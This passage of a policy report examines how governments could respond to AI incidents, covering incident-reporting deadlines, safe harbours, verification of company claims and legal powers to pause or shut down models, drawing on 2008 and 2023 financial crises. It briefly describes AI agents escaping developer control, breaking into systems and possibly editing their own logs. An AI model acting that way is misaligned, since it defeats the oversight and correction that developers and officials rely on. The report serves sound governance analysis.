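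| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in New York | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
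| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incidents, sorted by type | As under the Act | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| US federal demand of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Those affected and the public; no federal reporting office named | Immediately | Statement by the Super Intelligence Force, with no stated penalties |

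The state laws apply to very little of what has happened so far. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the laws' definition of an incident. Most categories of incident require actual harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists an exception for a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, but the statute limits this to deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

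Another gap in California's 24-hour rule is that it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, which usually means that somebody has been hurt. The recent escape of an agent that might disable a hospital tomorrow may not qualify. When the rule does apply, the report goes to whichever authority seems appropriate, so the most urgent reports could go to a local police force.

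The EU rules are broader but uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether the Act required this. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta reported that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

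Even where these rules apply, most of the deadlines are too long for an emergency. Take the invented escape from earlier, in which an agent spreads beyond recall after 72 hours, the developer needs 30 hours to notice and cloud companies need 10 to carry out an order. If the committee needs 12 hours to decide, the time left for notification is

72 − 30 − 10 − 12 = 20 hours

A report under New York's 72-hour rule could arrive 102 hours after the escape, 30 hours after recall had become impossible. A report filed at California's ordinary 15-day deadline would be useful only for learning lessons.

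Financial regulators already require faster notice than the EU's AI code, which allows five days for a report that a model has copied itself out of its developer's control. American banks must tell their main regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. The EU's DORA rules require financial firms to give a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Without the 24-hour limit, a firm could delay its report by classifying the incident slowly.

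*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a shorter reporting deadline of 24 hours from discovery, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment. It also defines an incident differently. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to explain why the model does not threaten national security, and would then report any event that weakens a claim in that explanation. This definition would cover capability jumps, which the harm-based laws mostly miss, but a developer that made only vague claims would have little to report.

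California may close some of its gaps. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing, though neither is law. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule or guidance document, so one report could eventually satisfy both state and federal requirements. For that to happen, the federal reporting system that Emil Michael is designing would need a written text that defines a reportable incident and gives an address for reports.

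### Whether to protect companies that report

The Super Intelligence Force changed its approach to incident reporting within about five weeks. In October it warned that it would not tolerate late notification. In mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, for companies that report critical incidents. Officials reportedly argued that existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. These details may be unreliable, because Emergent is a software company with a news blog and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting.

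The advice seems to give companies only limited protection. A federal agency can promise to withhold its own penalties, but it can't bind a state prosecutor or someone who sues for damages. As Hoefer points out, a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff. The October statement also told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. A cautious lawyer could still advise a client to say as little as possible.

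Congress may instead increase companies' liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable under civil and criminal law for hacking incidents. At present, companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when an agent hacks someone on its own, because the main US computer crime law requires proof of intent, so protection from liability is worth little to them. If the bill passed, a promise of leniency would become far more valuable to companies and far more expensive for victims.

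GovAI recommends pilot schemes for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. It also recommends tougher measures, including compulsory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, argues instead that near misses are generally better reported through voluntary channels, and that overly broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

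A precedent from finance supports the industry's position. American financial firms must report suspected money laundering, and the law shields them from lawsuits over those reports. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a firm can be punished for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. Few officials would want AI developers to over-report in this way. But in 2026 OpenAI and Google both withheld important news for weeks when disclosure was up to them, which is evidence against relying on goodwill.

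Much of the disagreement goes away if more severe events must be reported faster. A developer could be required to report every near miss in its monthly return, and to telephone immediately only about events on the list of convening triggers. Officials could then see patterns in the near misses without being called about each one.

The objection to a safe harbour is more serious. A company could neglect its security, predictably let an agent escape, and then avoid punishment by reporting it promptly. If the report is confidential, people whose systems the agent entered might never hear about it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance already leaves victims dangerously exposed, even though one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

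The law can protect reporting without excusing wrongdoing, as it does for money-laundering reports. A customer can't sue a bank for filing one, but the bank is still liable for its own crimes. American aviation has a similar rule. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA normally avoids a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

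An AI safe harbour along these lines would stop a regulator from basing a fine on the first report itself, provided the report was prompt and honest. The logs and other underlying evidence would remain available to courts. The protection would lapse if the company had ignored an earlier warning about the same fault or failed to tell the people affected. Some companies would still hold back from reporting because they fear lawsuits more than fines, but that seems acceptable in order to leave injured people a remedy.

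Victims, officials and the public also need to be told at different times. People whose systems an agent has entered need to know immediately, so that they can change passwords and check for damage. The public can often wait, and sometimes should. If a company found a weakness in widely used cryptography and followed the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate public disclosure, attackers would learn of the weakness before anyone had a fix.

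### What the first report should contain

The first report should be a phone call, with a short written version as soon as possible afterwards. The American rule for banks is a good model because it requires no particular form and very little detail. A company that has to fill in a long questionnaire will wait until it knows the answers. Given the 20 hours in the invented example, a limit of 12 hours from the first credible sign of an escape would leave a small margin. The call should cover:

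- what the company has seen, when it first saw it and how far back it has searched
- whether the activity is continuing, and who can stop it
- which model is involved, where copies of it are running and whether its weights may have left the company
- whose systems or safety the incident affects, and whether the company has told them
- what the company has done so far, and which records it has preserved
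- what it does not know, and when it will call again

California's reporting system must collect much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. That is enough for an annual summary, but an official responding to an incident might not be able to tell from it whether the agent was still running.

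The caller should keep observations apart from explanations. "The agent contacted 40 outside addresses" is an observation, which the company can confirm from its logs. "The agent misunderstood its instructions" is an explanation, and people tend to believe early explanations for longer than the evidence justifies. Officials should accept that some of the first report will be wrong. They should correct it in the next update without treating each error as deceit, or companies will go back to waiting until they are certain before they report.

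When a model's capabilities jump suddenly, the committee needs different information: what the model can do, how the company established this, who else could soon make the same discovery, and how long a repair would take. The company should send the technical method separately, over a secure channel to a handful of people, because a leaked report that included it could cause the harm the report is meant to prevent.

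The country also needs a single phone number for these calls that trained staff answer at any hour. OpenAI showed poor judgement when it sent its message to a public inbox in Australia, but a company with a serious warning should never have to search for the right contact.

### Checking the company's account

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts AI companies to manage their risks and lets government bodies verify what they claim. An emergency strains verification most. A committee will usually want to check three claims on the first night, and some are much harder to check than others.

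The company's claim that the activity has stopped is the easiest to test, because officials can check it within hours against cloud providers' and victims' own records of network traffic. Checking the claim that nobody else was affected requires searching all the relevant logs, which may take days. Explaining the cause can take weeks, so a committee should not wait for an explanation before issuing its first order.

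Logs are useful only if they are preserved unaltered. An agent that can break into another company's computers may also be able to edit its own records. The voluntary October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes collecting and retaining evidence among its ten practices, and Hoefer notes that it recommends tamper-resistant logs. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. These data should include the exact model version and the test environment's settings, because investigators can't reproduce what happened without them.

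GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the developer or user responsible. Tracing would serve roughly the same purpose for AI as the 20-character code did for financial firms. If the false murder tip had carried a traceable identifier, Philadelphia's police would have had somebody to call in July. Criminals would remove such identifiers, so tracing would help most with accidents.

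Government testers need access to a model before its release if they are to judge a company's claims quickly. If they first see the model during an emergency, they will have to spend the first hours learning how it works. In the United States, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models in advance under an executive order from June 2026, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Emergent. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on negotiated access. A company could withdraw its cooperation when officials start asking difficult questions, so the agreements should require continued access during an incident, to logs as well as the model.

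Outside investigators can add expertise that governments lack. OpenAI allowed a third party to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and published its own technical report. GovAI says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The company under investigation should not set the scope of the investigation.

Officials also need sources inside and outside the company who don't depend on its management. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they raise the alarm, and members of the public can report to the same state office as developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes users and victims as reporters alongside companies. Reports from these sources will be less precise, but they increase the chance that a hidden incident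 comes out, which gives managers a reason to report it first.

Every briefing should name the source of any claim that officials have not yet checked. The Super Intelligence Force did this in October, when its statement said that Anthropic had "informed us" that the activity had ceased. Curi and colleagues included the statement in a news report but attributed the claim to the government. One retelling had turned a company's unverified account into an official one, and a minister's briefing may go through several.

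## Securing legal powers before they are needed

Once a committee knows roughly what has happened, it needs to give a binding order. Between 14 September and 3 October 2008, American officials had to look for legal authority to act four times. They lent to AIG under a 1932 law, guaranteed money-market funds with a reserve meant for currency trading, and said that no law let them save the investment bank Lehman Brothers. For the largest rescue, they had to ask Congress for $700 billion.

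### AIG and Lehman Brothers

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows emergency lending beyond ordinary banks. The version in force in 2008 let the Federal Reserve lend to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five governors agreed. The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere, and the security had to satisfy the regional Federal Reserve bank making the loan. In March 2008, officials used the section to help rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. The Federal Reserve had not lent under it since the 1930s.

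On Monday 15 September, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs tried and failed to arrange a private loan for AIG. On Tuesday all five governors then in office voted to lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years, secured on its assets, which included profitable insurance companies. The government also took a 79.9% stake in the company. The section did not mention taking ownership of a borrower, and AIG's largest shareholder later sued over the stake. But the loan needed approval only from the governors and the regional bank, so AIG got the money before it ran out of cash.

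Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy the day before, when the same lending law was in force. Barclays had wanted to buy Lehman over the weekend, but British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could guarantee Lehman's debts, and the British regulator would not waive that requirement. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, have since maintained that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully rescue Lehman because it had too little good collateral.

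Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He reconstructed Lehman's finances and concluded that it had enough assets to secure the loan it needed. He found no sign that officials had examined the question that weekend. He also argues that Paulson in effect made the decision, although the law then gave the Treasury Secretary no role in such loans.

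The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority report supports part of Ball's case. The Federal Reserve gave the commission no written analysis showing that Lehman's collateral was insufficient, and the Fed's general counsel had signed an opinion in March 2009 that section 13(3) set no requirements for the amount or type of security.

Ball seems to have the better legal argument, because a lender that wants to make a loan can easily meet a test that depends on its own satisfaction. A loan may still have been unwise. Nobody could value Lehman's property loans reliably in a panic, and the officials may have been right that the public would lose money. But they had six months after Bear Stearns to write down what collateral they would accept from an investment bank. They didn't, so people still argue about whether they lacked the power to lend or chose not to use it.

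### A currency fund and a vote in Congress

Money-market funds invest in short-term debt and aim to return a dollar for every dollar invested. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and on 16 September its shares fell to 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $310 billion from similar funds that week. Deposit insurance did not cover these funds, and the Treasury had no programme to guarantee them.

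In September 2008 the Treasury controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve of about $50 billion that Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate. The law lets the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, use the reserve to deal in gold, foreign currencies and "other instruments of credit and securities". On Friday 19 September the Treasury announced that the reserve would back a guarantee for money-market funds, although this had little to do with exchange rates. Withdrawals slowed after the announcement, and the Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees without ever paying a claim. Two weeks later Congress barred the Treasury from using the reserve for such a guarantee again.

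The guarantee had only $50 billion behind it to cover more than $3 trillion, so it worked only because investors believed in it. Stretching a legal power is more dangerous in an AI incident, because an order works only if the developer obeys it, and the developer's lawyers may spot the weak legal basis within an hour.

Treasury staff had sketched a plan in April 2008 for buying banks' bad mortgage assets, but officials could find no existing law they could stretch to allow it. Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal on Saturday 20 September. It would have let him spend $700 billion and barred any court from reviewing his decisions. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell by 8.8% that day. The Senate then passed a revised bill, and the House approved it by 263 to 171 on 3 October.

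That proposal took 13 days to become law, with the President and the leaders of both parties in favour. Congress can't pass a contested law of that size much faster, yet 13 days is more than four times as long as the 72 hours that an AI committee might have.

The wording of the law mattered as much as its speed. It allowed the Treasury to buy "troubled assets", which a clause in the definition extended to any other financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary judged necessary for stability. Within two weeks, Paulson had changed his mind about buying mortgages and was using the clause to put $250 billion directly into banks. He told the heads of nine large banks that their regulators would require them to take the money if they refused, and all nine accepted the same day.

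### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Having learned from the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland had prepared for Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, to fail. Its financial regulator, FINMA, had a resolution plan for the bank and the legal power to turn some of its bonds into shares to absorb losses. When customers began withdrawing large amounts of money in March 2023, the authorities decided not to use the plan. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using it would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

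The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, instead relied on the constitution, which lets it issue temporary ordinances to counter existing or imminent threats of serious disruption. An ordinance of Thursday 16 March allowed the central bank to lend Credit Suisse more than the law had permitted, with a government guarantee for part of the money. By Sunday, a revised ordinance also let UBS, a larger rival, take over Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The government had announced in March 2022 that it wanted a permanent law for such guarantees, but a year later it had not sent one to parliament.

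Sunday's ordinance also contained a new sentence that let FINMA order a write-down of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Bondholders lost about CHF 16 billion, while shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion. On Monday morning the European Union's banking authorities announced that they would continue to make shareholders bear losses first. Bondholders challenged the write-down, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that it lacked a sufficient legal basis.

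The ordinances met their deadline, and Credit Suisse opened on Monday. But when officials write law over a weekend, they also decide who will bear the losses, and those people have no chance to object or protect themselves. A government that shuts down an AI model would similarly have to decide who bears the developer's lost revenue and its customers' losses, and it should do so before an emergency.

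### What makes a power usable

The table compares the legal position in the five cases.

| Case | Who held the power | Test | Tool | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG loan | Federal Reserve governors and a regional bank | Unusual and exigent circumstances; no adequate credit elsewhere; satisfactory security | Secured loan | No |
| Lehman Brothers | The same, though Paulson led the talks | The same | None used | No, if Ball is right |
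| Money-market guarantee | Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval | Secretary considers it necessary, consistent with stable exchange rates | Dealing in currencies and securities, stretched to cover a guarantee | No |
| $700 billion programme | Nobody before 3 October | None | None | Yes; 13 days |
| Credit Suisse | Federal Council | Existing or imminent threat of serious disruption | Temporary ordinance | No vote in parliament before acting |

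An official can use a power overnight if it is clear who holds it, what that person must establish, what the order can require, and that no further legislative vote is needed. The AIG loan met all of these conditions. The Lehman decision met them less well because officials outside the Federal Reserve led it and nobody had explained how the legal test applied. For the money-market guarantee, it was clear who held the power but doubtful whether the tool could be used for that purpose.

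FINMA's resolution power met all four conditions, but Swiss officials still did not use it because they thought the consequences would be worse than those of improvising. A power to shut down every copy of a popular model could go unused for the same reason if officials' only other option is to ask for voluntary cooperation. Officials also need intermediate steps that they would be willing to take on incomplete evidence.

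Drafting orders beforehand also saves time. In the hypothetical escape described earlier, the committee had 12 hours to decide. If lawyers need eight hours to find a legal basis and write the order, four remain for judging the evidence. With a tested template, the lawyers might need only one hour.

### What the United States could order within 72 hours

An AI committee might want to gather information, delay a release, restrict who can use a model, halt a training run, cut off computing power or order a complete shutdown. No single American law covers all six steps, so the government would have to combine powers from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

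The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the broadest of these laws. After declaring a national emergency, the President can investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Act would probably cover a foreign gang using an American model, but it would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco unless officials could find a substantial foreign source for the danger.

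Even where the power exists, officials may not have written the rules they need to use it. In January 2021 President Trump used this law to order the Commerce Department to write rules that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and let the department cut off those behind cyberattacks. Three years later the department had only proposed the rules.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government can also use it to demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a new one could quickly restore the requirement.

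The Act also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities", so he could perhaps reserve a data centre's capacity for government work and leave a developer without it. But Congress designed these powers to get goods produced, and using them to stop a training run would stretch the law at least as far as the money-market guarantee did. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so lawyers need to check its status before an emergency.

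Export controls have been the most effective tool so far, but they let the Commerce Department bar only foreign nationals from using a model. The department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic worked as a shutdown because the company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users. A developer that had checked its customers' nationality could obey the same letter and continue to serve Americans. Such a letter also wouldn't stop an American team from continuing a dangerous test on American computers.

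By contrast, emergency cyber directives are quick and well defined, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. In December 2020, after attackers had planted malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds, the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on a Sunday night. Agencies had to disconnect the affected products at once and report by noon on Monday. CISA could probably do the same for an AI model that agencies use, but hospitals and private banks would not have to comply.

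The President's main order on advanced AI gives the government little new power to compel developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But the order leaves other legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one against Anthropic ten days later.

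Officials can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Super Intelligence Force has set 31 December as the date by which leading developers should hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers may well comply to stay on good terms with the White House. Paulson's meeting with the nine banks is a better guide to how requests work in an emergency, because the banks knew that their regulators could compel them. An AI developer that refuses a request to halt a training run faces no comparable threat.

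The Washington think tank CNAS had noticed these gaps before the incidents of 2026. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended planning for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed, and preparing for specific scenarios so that officials could act faster. In July, Representative Ted Lieu called for the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. He referred to recent White House restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that improvised action did not reassure him.

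### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has clearer powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model itself. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

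A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes such a measure, but the procedural rules that the Act borrows from EU product law make an exception for urgent cases. The Commission should decide in advance what counts as urgent, who has to sign and how it would justify acting without hearing from the provider first.

The main legal problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when the escapes of July and September happened. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that it no longer applies once an agent is loose on the internet. A developer could reply that such testing means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that nobody planned the escape.

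Guidance from July 2025 also supports the Commission, because it treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run. That argument is stronger for a model that the company later sells in Europe than for one it keeps to itself, and no court has settled the point. The Commission can bar a model from the European market, but it can't send inspectors to stop a training run in Texas.

British ministers have the widest formal powers. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of communications, health services and supplies of money or energy. Ministers can use the regulations to prohibit activities and take over property, and can make them before the damage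 occurs.

The Act sets a strict test for emergency regulations. An emergency must be happening or about to happen, the need for the regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with it. The regulations must also be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. A spreading attack on hospitals would meet this test, but a laboratory's discovery that its new model can break widely used cryptography might not, unless ministers could show that serious damage was close.

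Ministers did not use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act that Parliament passed in a few days. A power that officials have avoided for so long may be hard to use well at the start of an incident, although the US Federal Reserve used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act for Bear Stearns after some 70 years of disuse. Most leading models also run on computers abroad. British regulations could stop British companies from using a model, but they might not bind its developer.

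The next table lists the most plausible legal basis for each step, assuming that the incident is serious enough to meet each legal test and that the developer and its computers are in the United States.

| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Defense Production Act, with a new order | AI Act demand or test, if the research exemption doesn't apply | Emergency regulations, for records and companies in Britain |
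| Delay a release | Export controls, for foreign users | AI Act restriction on the EU market | Emergency regulations, if serious damage is about to occur |
| Restrict access | Export controls; cyber directive for civilian federal agencies | AI Act restriction on the EU market | Emergency regulations, for use in Britain |
| Halt a training run | No clear power | Doubtful, and hard to enforce abroad | None in practice |
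| Cut computing power | Defense Production Act, untested; emergency economic powers if the threat is foreign | None in the AI Act | Only for data centres in Britain |
| Order a shutdown | No general power over a domestic model | Withdrawal from the EU market | Emergency regulations, for use in Britain |

Of the powers in the table, those over training runs are the weakest, and all three governments have firmer powers over products that people already depend on. This is unfortunate, because stopping a run usually harms few people outside the company and may be the only way to prevent an unreleased model from becoming more dangerous.

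In the United States, a warrant might cover part of the first row of the table. A judge can issue one within hours, but only with probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Since the main federal computer crime law requires intent, a break-in that an AI agent carries out without instructions may not be a crime. Officials would then have to use another legal route or trust the company to hand over its logs.

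### The bills in Congress and California's plan

Most of the American proposals would fill at least part of this gap. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published the state's recommendations on 18 November.

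| Proposal | Who could act | Condition | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Model is dangerous | Blocking the model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Advanced model lacks approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, serious and immediate danger | Release; emergency halts |
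| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Model could cause catastrophic harm | Emergency action by the developer |
| California's recommendations | State government | Emergency | Immediate shutdown; separately, limits on AI that designs its own successors |

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the most common voluntary request into a legal duty. This would have given officials a straightforward way to delay Fable 5 in June. A release licence alone would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

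The FRONTIER Act has changed most since the summer. The original version, introduced on 23 July, would have set uniform national standards, partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

An earlier draft relied on the courts. If an independent verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could have asked a judge to block it, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes. A judge is a useful check and can issue a temporary order within a day. But the government would first have to wait for the verifier's finding and then explain it to a judge who has no technical staff, so this route suits a planned release better than an attack in progress.

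The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving officials a power they could use overnight. The Commerce Secretary would give the order, and the bill's sponsors describe "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally, so it could cover some dangers that a release licence would not.

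However, its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary might have the power to halt a model but no evaluators to identify which one to halt. Bringing forward the duties to report incidents and preserve records would cost companies little and make the emergency power much safer to use.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An order to do so is useless if the company has no working procedure, a problem the other proposals could easily overlook. However, the bill's threshold of catastrophic harm is too high for many decisions on the first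 night of an incident, when the committee may know only that an agent has escaped and is still active.

In a similar plan, the Governor of California recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a state order could reach them directly. The companies or the federal government might challenge such an order because it would also affect customers in every other state and abroad.

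The federal proposals have little time left. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from July, described the seven weeks between a discussion draft and the introduced FRONTIER bill as fast for Congress, but more than four months later the bill still had not become law. A shutdown power has some Republican support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". California may move sooner, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra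 Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Broad and narrow powers

A legislature can grant a broad power to take any step officials consider necessary, or narrow powers limited to listed steps and conditions. The 2008 rescues are an argument for broad powers. Congress did not foresee an insurer with billions in credit default swaps when it wrote section 13(3), or a run on money-market funds when it created a currency reserve. Even the $700 billion law was useful mainly because its definition of assets included a loosely worded clause.

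This evidence is somewhat skewed, because far more books are written about crises in which officials had to improvise than about those in which a narrow power was enough. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank in a morning under ordinary banking law, and CISA's SolarWinds directive required no creative legal interpretation. Narrow powers seem to work well for events that somebody anticipated, and broad powers are valuable for events that nobody did.

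Broadly worded powers also cause problems during an incident. A company is more likely to contest an order if its legal basis is vague. Officials may hesitate because they can't predict what a court would accept. As with Lehman, they can also decline to act and later blame the law, since the wording is too loose for anyone to prove them wrong. A government could also use a broad power over AI against a company whose politics it disliked.

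A new law can leave officials with fewer options than before. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Any new statute should therefore state that existing powers, such as export controls, remain available.

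A sensible law would combine several narrow orders with one broad reserve power. The narrow orders would cover the steps that a committee is most likely to need: preserving and handing over records, pausing a test or training run, delaying a release, suspending some or all access to a model, and cutting off a specific customer's computing power. Each would name the official who signs it. The text of a pause order might read:

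> The Director may order a developer or its computing provider to suspend a model's training or operation for up to 72 hours if the Director finds in writing that there are reasonable grounds to believe the model is causing serious harm or creates an imminent risk of it, and that no less disruptive step would prevent the harm in time.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is deliberately a lower standard than proof, so that the Director can act on an escape before anyone has been hurt. The time limit reduces the harm a mistaken suspension can do. Including the computing provider matters because a developer may be slow to respond, or may have lost control of the system that would carry out the order. For a longer suspension, the law could require more signatures and stronger evidence.

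The reserve power would cover dangers that nobody had listed. If the narrow powers were not enough, it might let the head of government order any proportionate step for a few days, on the written advice of the technical agency. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is a reasonable model for the conditions on its use. After a discovery like December's cryptographic weaknesses, officials could use the reserve power to require companies to delay publishing an attack method or to speed up a repair.

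The law also has to specify who pays for the losses when an order turns out to be unnecessary. If developers bear every loss, they have a reason to fight each order and to report less. If the government compensates them in full, officials may hesitate to issue orders, and careless companies get free insurance. One compromise is to compensate developers for mistaken orders only if they had reported promptly and met their safety duties, and to let hospitals and other essential services claim emergency help regardless of who was at fault.

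## Preparing staff, tools and exercises

A committee can have every legal power it needs and still fail because nobody is ready to carry out its orders. During the bank run of March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank was allowed to borrow from the Federal Reserve and owned securities to offer as collateral. But it had pledged little collateral beforehand, and in 2022 it had not tested its ability to borrow. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank could not quickly move securities from the institutions holding them. Supervisors and bank staff spent the Thursday night of the run looking for usable collateral but still didn't have enough by morning.

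Better preparation might not have saved the bank. At the end of 2022 its largest securities portfolio was worth about $76 billion at market prices, just over half the $142 billion that customers withdrew on Thursday or were about to withdraw on Friday. But a loan might have kept the bank open until the weekend. In July 2023 American regulators advised banks to test their emergency borrowing regularly.

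### Living wills

Since the 2010 reforms, the largest American banks have had to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could fail in an orderly way. A plan shows what each subsidiary does, who depends on it and which services must continue. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, and four of the five had fixed the main faults by the end of the year. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022, about three months before it failed, which was too late for the plan to help much.

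Large international banks must also issue loss-absorbing debt, which the authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank fails. Credit Suisse had roughly CHF 57 billion of this debt and a resolution plan, but the Swiss authorities still chose to improvise. Officials need to believe that a prepared option will work before they will use it.

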